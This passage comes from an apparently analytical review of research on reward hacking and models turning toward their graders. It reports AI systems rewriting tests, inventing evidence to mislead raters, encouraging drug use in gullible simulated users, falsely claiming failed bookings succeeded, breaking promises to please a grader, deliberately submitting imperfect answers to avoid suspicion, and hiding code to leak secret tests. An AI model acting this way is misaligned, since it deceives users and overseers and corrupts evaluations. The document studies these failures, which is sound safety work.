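In most cases the flawed reward and the true one remained positively correlated even as the networks exploited the difference. So training a capable policy against an evaluator that is usually right can still produce bad behavior. Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Every detector did about as badly as guessing in at least one of five tests.

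These results refute any general claim that gaming must grow smoothly with ability. They are much weaker evidence for the threshold argument. The networks were small and weren't trained on text, and a fixed formula calculated their reward, so there was no rater to predict. The networks differed in their skill at driving or planning. The "true" rewards are also partly a matter of choice. The larger COVID network kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average by acting early, and it failed only because the true reward counted the political damage from early restrictions.

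### When honest work pays too little

Wu and Tang's models went back to rewriting their tests after a period of honest programming. This return to gaming has a different cause, and the reward scheme explains much of it. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more only if it passed every test, with no credit for passing only some. If honest and gaming attempts both compile, gaming earns more on average whenever it succeeds more often.

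The early rewrites mostly failed. Once the models had learned to write tests that always passed, gaming earned a higher reward on every problem they could not reliably solve. A developer who looked only at step 20 would have thought the gaming was going away.

Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating start at a similar point in their number puzzles. In two models, cheating began when the rate of honest success stopped rising, and in others it began when that rate fell. The second pattern is harder to interpret because the cheating itself could have caused the fall.

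If models game tests mainly because they can't do the work, stronger models should game them less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found something like this across 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system. Each coding agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program repeatedly. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. For example, the visible tests for a database task checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query.

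Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Nearly all models passed nearly all visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. No model's average gap was zero. The gap grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 among tasks over 25,000 lines. More rounds of revision did not reliably help and sometimes made the worst cases worse.

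The measure counts honest failure as gaming. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that built each feature in good faith and failed to make them work together would also show a gap. Zhao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the specification already requires the features to work together, but an agent can fail that requirement without exploiting anything. Stronger models probably improve on the measure partly because they program better.

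*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less gaming in larger models. But even with its best reward and training data, the gaming rate at 32 billion parameters was 11.9 percent. With a poorer reward, a model of that size still learned in the wrong direction on average.

### Why ability helps in one case and hurts in another

The traffic networks got worse as they grew, while the coding agents got better, probably because the two evaluators score good work differently. In SpecBench, a correct program passes every visible test, so an agent that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the traffic simulation, stopping the cars scores higher than merging them well, so greater skill leads a policy toward stopping them.

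Human raters create both situations. As a model gets better at the task, it games raters less if they would also approve the right answer, but not if they prefer a confident mistake to the truth. The threshold argument depends on the second situation, which is the only one that the error share e describes.

Much recent evidence from coding therefore concerns the less worrying kind of gaming, which could decline while the other kind grows.

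### What the axes leave out

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model's knowledge of its evaluator. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimization and the sizes of the models. Pan and colleagues varied model size, training, control and information about the simulated world. SpecBench compares models by their scores on a general exam, and its agents could all read the visible tests, so the stronger ones had no special access to the grader. Larger language models usually understand people better, but they also program better and make fewer mistakes, so a plot of gaming against size mixes all these effects.

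If human ratings define quality on the vertical axis, the curve also cannot show errors that the raters share. Suppose a policy learns to sound more authoritative in a way that makes its answers 1 point worse on an accurate scale but leads raters to overestimate them by 2 points more than before. The raters' scores would rise by 1 point, and a researcher who trusted those scores would record an improvement. If the policy deceived raters well enough, the curve would never turn down.

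Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels but misses the gap between labels and human intentions, which they name as a separate source of over-optimization. Raychev and colleagues are similarly cautious about their standard, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of new pairs of human-written stories. They do not claim that it measures literary quality or stays reliable on stories that trained policies write.

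Something similar happened in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, according to Stiennon and colleagues. Labelers rated the policy's summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor. The labelers had liked summaries that copied from the text. In the later project, the researchers trained the labelers more carefully and checked their judgments. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. This is a sensible remedy for mistakes that researchers can see, but it doesn't correct mistakes that they share with the labelers.

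Gao's curves can still be used to study rater errors if we treat the proxy as a flawed rater and the gold model as the truth. On that reading, a policy exploits a flawed rater gradually, and a better rater delays the damage. The analogy is fair for the arithmetic, but a small network's errors may be nothing like human blind spots. The policy also could not have predicted those errors in advance, because its training text contained a great deal about people but nothing about this proxy.

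### Varying knowledge of the evaluator

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, came closer by measuring what models knew about their evaluator during training. They trained models to write programs using incomplete tests with three known loopholes, and kept a complete set of tests as the gold standard. In the main run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then collapsed to 12 percent. Gaming rose sharply over the last 60 steps, reaching about 65 percent.

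At many points in the run, the researchers showed the model a program and asked whether it solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and what loophole might explain any difference. Two other language models scored the replies. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the test results, and then at explaining loopholes. All three abilities improved before gaming became frequent, and when a version of the model scored high while gaming was still rare, it went on to game the tests often. Developers might be able to use such questions as an early warning.

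The order of events doesn't establish that knowledge caused the gaming, since the same training produced both. An example from the paper suggests that a model can use a trick before it understands that it is one. At step 40, the model wrote an object that claimed to equal anything and thought this was a legitimate solution. By step 140, it was using the same trick while stating that the trick did not solve the problem.

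Beigi and colleagues found better evidence of a causal role by removing the internal signals associated with all three abilities, which reduced gaming and left most of the model's programming skill intact. Because they removed the three together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the ability to predict the evaluator. When they temporarily rewarded the model using the complete tests, gaming declined, but the model could still answer the questions about loopholes and quickly resumed gaming under the flawed tests.

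To test the threshold argument, researchers would need to directly control how much a model knows about its evaluator while holding its other abilities constant. They could train several copies of one model on the same amount of text about how an evaluator judges answers. For one copy, all the text would accurately describe the evaluator it was about to face. For the others, the share would be three-quarters, half, a quarter or none, and the rest would describe an invented evaluator in the same style, so that each copy read as much about evaluators in general as the others. The researchers would then test ordinary skills to check that the copies were still equally capable.

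The evaluator would prefer a wrong answer to the right one on 5 percent of inputs, following about a dozen patterns that the researchers had planted. It would have to reject good work in these cases, since otherwise the experiment would only measure gaming by models that can't do the task. The text would describe the evaluator's habits without suggesting that anyone exploit them. Before reinforcement learning, each copy would predict the evaluator's verdicts on new answers. The researchers would then measure what share of the evaluator's errors it spotted and what share of its guesses were right.

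The researchers would then put every copy through the same reinforcement learning several times. If gaming increased a little with each step in knowledge, that would support the reply that the change is gradual. If there were a threshold, the copies would game very little up to one level of knowledge and a great deal just above it, and the researchers could add more levels around that point to see whether the jump remained. If all the copies gamed equally, that would suggest that the copies learned to game through trial and error and that knowing the evaluator mattered little. Reinforcement learning would also teach the copies about the evaluator, so the researchers would have to repeat the prediction test throughout each run and pay most attention to the early part.

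At the end, the researchers would test what the copies had learned by describing a new evaluator with different errors and giving no further training. A model that had learned a set of tricks would keep using them, while one that worked out what its evaluator would approve could switch at once.

Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with larger models, because a model may need both knowledge and skill before it benefits from gaming its evaluators. They would also need to repeat it with human raters whose errors they had established by slow, careful checking. The human version would be expensive, since Gao and colleagues used a gold model because people's judgments cost too much. It would probably be limited to short answers and two or three levels of knowledge.

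## Experiments in which models learned to mislead human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people. Raters spent about 150 hours judging a model's work from before and after training, and the researchers compared the raters' verdicts with the right answers.

### More approval without more right answers

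In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right, which isn't long enough to read it. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

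These raters supplied none of the reward in training. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on earlier verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, raters in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched raters' verdicts almost as closely as raters matched one another.

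The table gives the results as percentages, except approval, which is given as a change in percentage points. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which items the model failed don't affect it.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
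| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9 before, 58.5 after | 41.0 before, 65.1 after |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 before, 48.2 after | 46.7 before, 70.2 after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 before, 45.7 after | 29.6 before, 47.9 after |

Approval rose each time, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training. The raters put in no less effort with the trained model. Those judging answers used their full three minutes for both models, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

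Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs also often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas before training they had typically failed the first one.

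As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for answers that matched the answer key and programs that passed every test. Raters judged 160 of the original 250 items. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved increased much less than under the original rewards. The larger increase in the original experiment therefore probably came from its rewards, which models could earn with work that only looked right, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

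### Passages the model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question task. During training, the model received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

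They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure in training entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support a claim that strong. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference. They also did not repeat the human study, so they did not test whether the model became more convincing while its accuracy stayed the same, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported.

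According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents in the time they have, and that common training software also cuts off long inputs. They added that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since raters often judge answers about documents they haven't read. It is less convincing for the policy, because a developer would normally let a model read the document it is asked about. The paper had also presented its training as standard without mentioning the cuts.

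The question task therefore shows that a model can learn to sound right when it can't find the answer and its evaluator can't check what it says. This resembles the gaming that Wu and Tang saw on programming problems their models could rarely solve. The task reveals little about a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one because raters prefer it, which is the case that matters most to the threshold argument.

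The programming result is more reliable, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

The programming result suggests that training did not select for everything that misled the raters. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters struggled to read them and relied on their own simple tests. But the reward came entirely from running two tests, and nobody read the programs during training, so training cannot have favored tangled code for its effect on readers. The tangled logic was probably a side effect of passing easy tests or of the length limit.

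### Two users in a hundred

Some raters are easier to mislead than others, and a model that can tell them apart may treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users described a harmful desire in a therapy-like conversation, and others wanted advice on whether to try something harmful. Others asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip using a tool whose failure they didn't see.

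At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. The model had already gone through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds it began encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. This behavior became more extreme as training continued.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users manipulable. A short description of each user could imply that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also gave it two cases that differed only in the user's character, and it encouraged one user but not the other. They report that the result did not depend on telling the model that the manipulable users were gullible.

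The model gamed raters selectively by type because this earned the most reward. Encouraging everyone would have pleased 2 percent of users and displeased the rest, while treating everyone well would have lost the approval of the 2 percent. Telling the two groups apart would be difficult if the model had to infer a stranger's weaknesses from a few words, but here the description gave it most of the information it needed. A fairly weak model could therefore predict a small group of raters very accurately.

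Selective gaming is also hard to find. If 2 percent of users are manipulable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a manipulable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with that share of manipulable users and the original.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. They also used a language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to discourage users from traveling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

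When the researchers asked the trained model to reason before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. Sometimes it described manipulating the user for that purpose, and in rare cases it stated a harmful motive. This looks more like strategy than anything in Wen and colleagues' results. But the training had not included written reasoning, and the model may just be justifying a reply it would have given anyway.

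The users were simulated, and some of their feedback was unrealistic. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because only a small minority of users need to respond this way. They also acknowledge an important difference from standard RLHF, in which the model generally knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer. It can then exploit only mistakes that many raters share.

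### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The model had learned partly from a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also included other changes, such as better memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal.

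A hypothetical calculation shows how harmless-looking changes could do this. Suppose flattery gains 2 points from user ratings and loses 1 point from the main signal, and user ratings make up a share w of the total reward. Flattery then increases the total reward when 2w is greater than 1 − w, or when w is above one-third. If w starts at 25 percent and three changes would each add 5 percentage points, any one change leaves w below that threshold, but all three together raise it to 40 percent. OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights or reported an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

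OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh users' approval in a small trial against some expert testers' unease, and it sided with the users. The DeepLearning.AI article said OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI says only that some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

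OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

Users' reactions therefore both contributed to the problem and helped reveal it, probably because a thumbs-up rates a single reply, while people who use a chatbot for days notice a pattern. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

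The episode followed an update that gave an existing model new training, and OpenAI attributes it to the reward, though it is often treated as a warning about more capable models. Behavior can evidently change abruptly between releases without any jump in the model's ability to predict people. Flattery is also a poor test of that ability, since even models with no feedback training tend to side with the user.

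### How well AI systems can already persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recent models can change people's beliefs when instructed to try. In the first study, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the positions, were paid to research them and competed for cash prizes.

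The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written at points in their own conversations, but they still did worse than the AI by 4.1 points. In another study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

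The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without that limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims, and whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

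A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a reader who did nothing but check the 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each. If raters respond in the same way, a model could learn to persuade them just by adding claims. Each additional claim might earn slightly more approval, so training could gradually reinforce the habit. The model would not need to understand any particular rater.

But the people in these studies were giving their opinions on policy, while raters often have a factual answer to check and a reason to check it. The researchers also told the AI to persuade and did not train it on people's approval. So the experiments show that the ability to persuade is already high, but not how much of it RLHF would lead a model to use against raters. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed earlier systems, rate the evidence on persuasion as only weakly plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues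 provide much stronger evidence of persuasive ability, though their participants were also volunteers talking to strangers by text.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about politics but not about RLHF, because raters give their verdicts immediately and training uses those verdicts even if the raters later have doubts.

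### Habit or strategy

Williams and colleagues saw misleading behavior grow over several rounds of training. Wen and colleagues collected human verdicts only before and after training, so their results fit either gradual growth or a jump. Neither experiment tested for a threshold in ability. Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they tuned the training less carefully for those models, so differences between sizes would mean little.

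None of the misleading behavior clearly required an explicit model of the rater. Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict the tests that people would write. A simpler explanation is that the model was trained to write programs that pass two easy tests, and such programs will often pass other easy tests, whoever writes them. The model that targeted 2 percent of users had to distinguish between kinds of people, but it could have done so by learning to match certain descriptions with certain replies. Training on approval can therefore go wrong well before a model understands its raters as Cotra's Alex does. This supports the reply that the problem starts early and in simple forms, but it doesn't show how much worse the problem would become in a model that did understand its raters.

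If the raters stay the same, a model that misleads them deliberately could get the same approval and error rates as one that does so out of habit. Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a hidden cue, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Their model may have had no comparable intention to deceive, or the detector may have failed for another reason, such as having learned to recognize only one kind of deception.

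A better test would again be to describe a new rater to the model without training it further. Researchers could tell the question-answering model that the next rater has three hours and will check every quotation, then see whether it still invents evidence. In the therapy task, they could describe a user who is gullible but always gives a thumbs-down to anyone who encourages drug use. A model that had learned to respond to gullibility would still encourage this user to take drugs, whereas one that predicted the rating would not. The 7-billion-parameter models that Wen and colleagues trained would probably keep doing what training had rewarded, regardless of the description. The result would be harder to guess for a model that can explain how its raters work and what they are likely to miss.

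## Whether reinforcement learning turns frontier models toward their graders

If a model has learned to work out what its evaluator rewards, its behavior should change when it starts to believe the evaluator rewards something else. A model that follows fixed habits, or tries to do what its developers want, should mostly carry on as before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, used this difference to test copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its training. This is the most direct test so far of whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on its beliefs about its grader.

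They call this behavior reward-seeking. The term doesn't cover repeating what earned reward in the past, which is consistent with Turner's distinction between a model shaped by reward and one that aims at it. In ordinary use, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one, because graders usually reward what the developers wanted.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers used training to give the model a belief about what its grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognize a test and respond to that instead. They had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles, forum threads and other documents set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. A model trained to predict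 this text learns the claim as background knowledge. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might simply imitate such an AI.

Teaching a model one belief at a time about what others want was not enough to show whom it was trying to please. In an early trial, the researchers gave a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and it wrote list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too.

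To prevent this, the final documents give the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The model follows the grader's preference if the first copy writes double quotation marks more often than the second, and users' preference if it writes them less often.

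Højmark and colleagues used three such choices of style, none of which affects whether the code works. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership (representing the developer), and EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least to a model writing code.

They measured the difference between the two copies as a log-odds gap:

gap = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ is the share of answers that use a style when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is the share when the other party prefers it. A positive gap means the model uses the style more often when the grader prefers it. The formula compares odds because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. A rise from 50 to 60 percent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98 to 99 percent doubles them. Comparing odds can exaggerate tiny changes at the extremes, but the main analysis showed the same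 trend when the researchers repeated it in percentage points.

### Models whose aims the researchers knew

A faulty method might make every model appear to side with the grader. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they told the model to act for one party in tasks where the three wanted different things, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model's written reasoning rephrased to leave out the instruction, and trained the copy on the edited attempts.

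On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each copy served. The copy that served the grader, for example, used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader favored them and users didn't than in the opposite case. The method did less well with the copy that served users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy, not the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and training had moved the copy toward users on all four kinds of task. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests the method is better at detecting which way training has moved a model than at ranking the parties a model serves.

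They also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which had used reinforcement learning on programming problems until the models learned to tamper with the tests that graded them. One was another copy of gpt-oss-120b. The grader's preference shifted the use of list comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the copy that had learned to cheat. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less deeply.

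The result for gpt-oss-120b bears on the second reply to the threshold argument, that approval training may teach a model a few tricks that earn reward without teaching it to seek approval itself. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, and a model that had learned only to tamper with tests would not be expected to change how it built its lists to suit a grader. Earlier research had found that reward hacking can spread to other misconduct. In gpt-oss-120b, it came with a broader tendency to follow the grader.

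### What changed as o3 trained

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities before giving it any safety training. The researchers took four evenly spaced checkpoints, or saved copies, from this run. From each checkpoint they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the versions on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these involved an ethical conflict, such as pressure to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers recorded only the style of the code.

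Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or EU law. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers put the probability of a real increase at essentially 100 percent in each case. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed much less, though the probability that it grew for users against EU law was 98 percent.

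The change also varied by type of task. On short Python tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three parties clearly grew. On longer programming exercises, the evidence that it grew was weak. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The researchers also tested honesty, because a disagreement about quotation marks is harmless. To get permission to work on a task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only with that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column applies the formula above to the published percentages.

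| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In both conditions, it mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. In a second test, the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The difference between conditions was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

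In one attempt, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint's reasoning included a point from the documents, that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. The reasoning also included a prediction that the unit tests would fail if the model kept a promise not to use the tool. The model then made the promise and used the tool anyway.

The individual percentages call for some caution, because at the early checkpoint both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate. This may be because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable, because both discuss honesty at length.

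### A slope, a jump or too few points

The four checkpoints are too few to show whether the change was gradual. Long stretches of training separate them, so a jump that took a hundredth of the run would look like a steady climb between two checkpoints. Averaging over 14 kinds of task would also smooth out jumps that came at different times. The gap grew at nearly every checkpoint on two kinds of task. This is slight evidence against a single jump from nothing, but a large jump with small increases around it would look much the same. The honesty test used only the early and late checkpoints, so it can't show how the change progressed between them.

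All four checkpoints also come from a single training run. The threshold argument is mainly about what happens from one generation of models to the next, which checkpoints from o3 alone cannot settle.

When the researchers asked directly, every checkpoint could report the grader's preferences almost without error. The late checkpoint differed in how much it acted on them. Further reinforcement learning made a large difference even though the researchers had given both checkpoints this knowledge. That counts against the threshold argument, in which the ability to predict the evaluator is decisive.

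Part of the difference is that later checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader more often. In the longest fifth of written reasoning on the ten tasks with ethical conflicts, the share that mentioned the implanted preferences rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model had recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew overall, but on each of those ten tasks this left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts, so the comparison is rough. A model whose reasoning increasingly mentions its grader without a reminder is arguably turning toward it, even if earlier checkpoints would also have followed the grader once their reasoning mentioned it.

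### What models write about their graders

Earlier in 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya had described on OpenAI's alignment research blog how o3 began to write about its graders during the same training. The term "metagaming" in their post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone might score or monitor its work, even though the task doesn't mention scoring or monitoring.

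In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of this kind. It never made that remark in tests of engineering ability, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common in a task where reasoning length hardly changed. The model increasingly used its own terms, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it.

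The model's reasoning about evaluation also depended on incentives. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. As training progressed, it became more likely to reason about being evaluated. This increase did not appear when a low score would block deployment instead.

In many of the alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before. Yet Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold argument, which attributes the turn toward evaluators to the extra reward available from their mistakes. One possible explanation is that reasoning about the grader helps even when the grader is right. If hidden tests check for a requirement that the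 instructions state vaguely, a model that reasons about what the tests will check does the task better. Training could then reinforce this habit well before the model encounters many errors worth exploiting.

The transcripts are hard to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post about this work, doubts that the transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya claim. The model switches between theories about its situation, and it often uses "training" and "evaluation" as if they meant the same thing. Højmark and colleagues agree that such reasoning often has no clear connection to what the model then does, which is one reason they measured behavior instead.

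### Awareness of graders that models don't write down

A model can also take account of its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues summarize evidence of this from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Using a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

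Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and ones that were not. This difference grew stronger over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. So the model was using that representation to earn reward. In the much smaller models that Wu and Tang studied, the representation of being evaluated tracked gaming only weakly. The reward Claude Fable 5 lost could have come from gaming, from honest work that depended on knowing what the grader checks, or from both.

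Anthropic also reports that an early version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Ngo and colleagues had predicted this sort of behavior, in which a model exploits a flaw and considers whether anyone will notice.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

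METR (2026) found evidence of open gaming by a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested before the model's release in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives each model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

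METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

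The model cheated so much that METR could not measure its ability reliably. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that the model cheated on tasks and invented research results.

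These results don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is more reward-seeking than earlier models. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, and a model that copies an answer it finds may only be finishing the task the quickest way. Submitting code to uncover hidden tests is better evidence, because it makes sense only for a model with some idea of how its work will be graded. METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later similarly took into account how they were scored.

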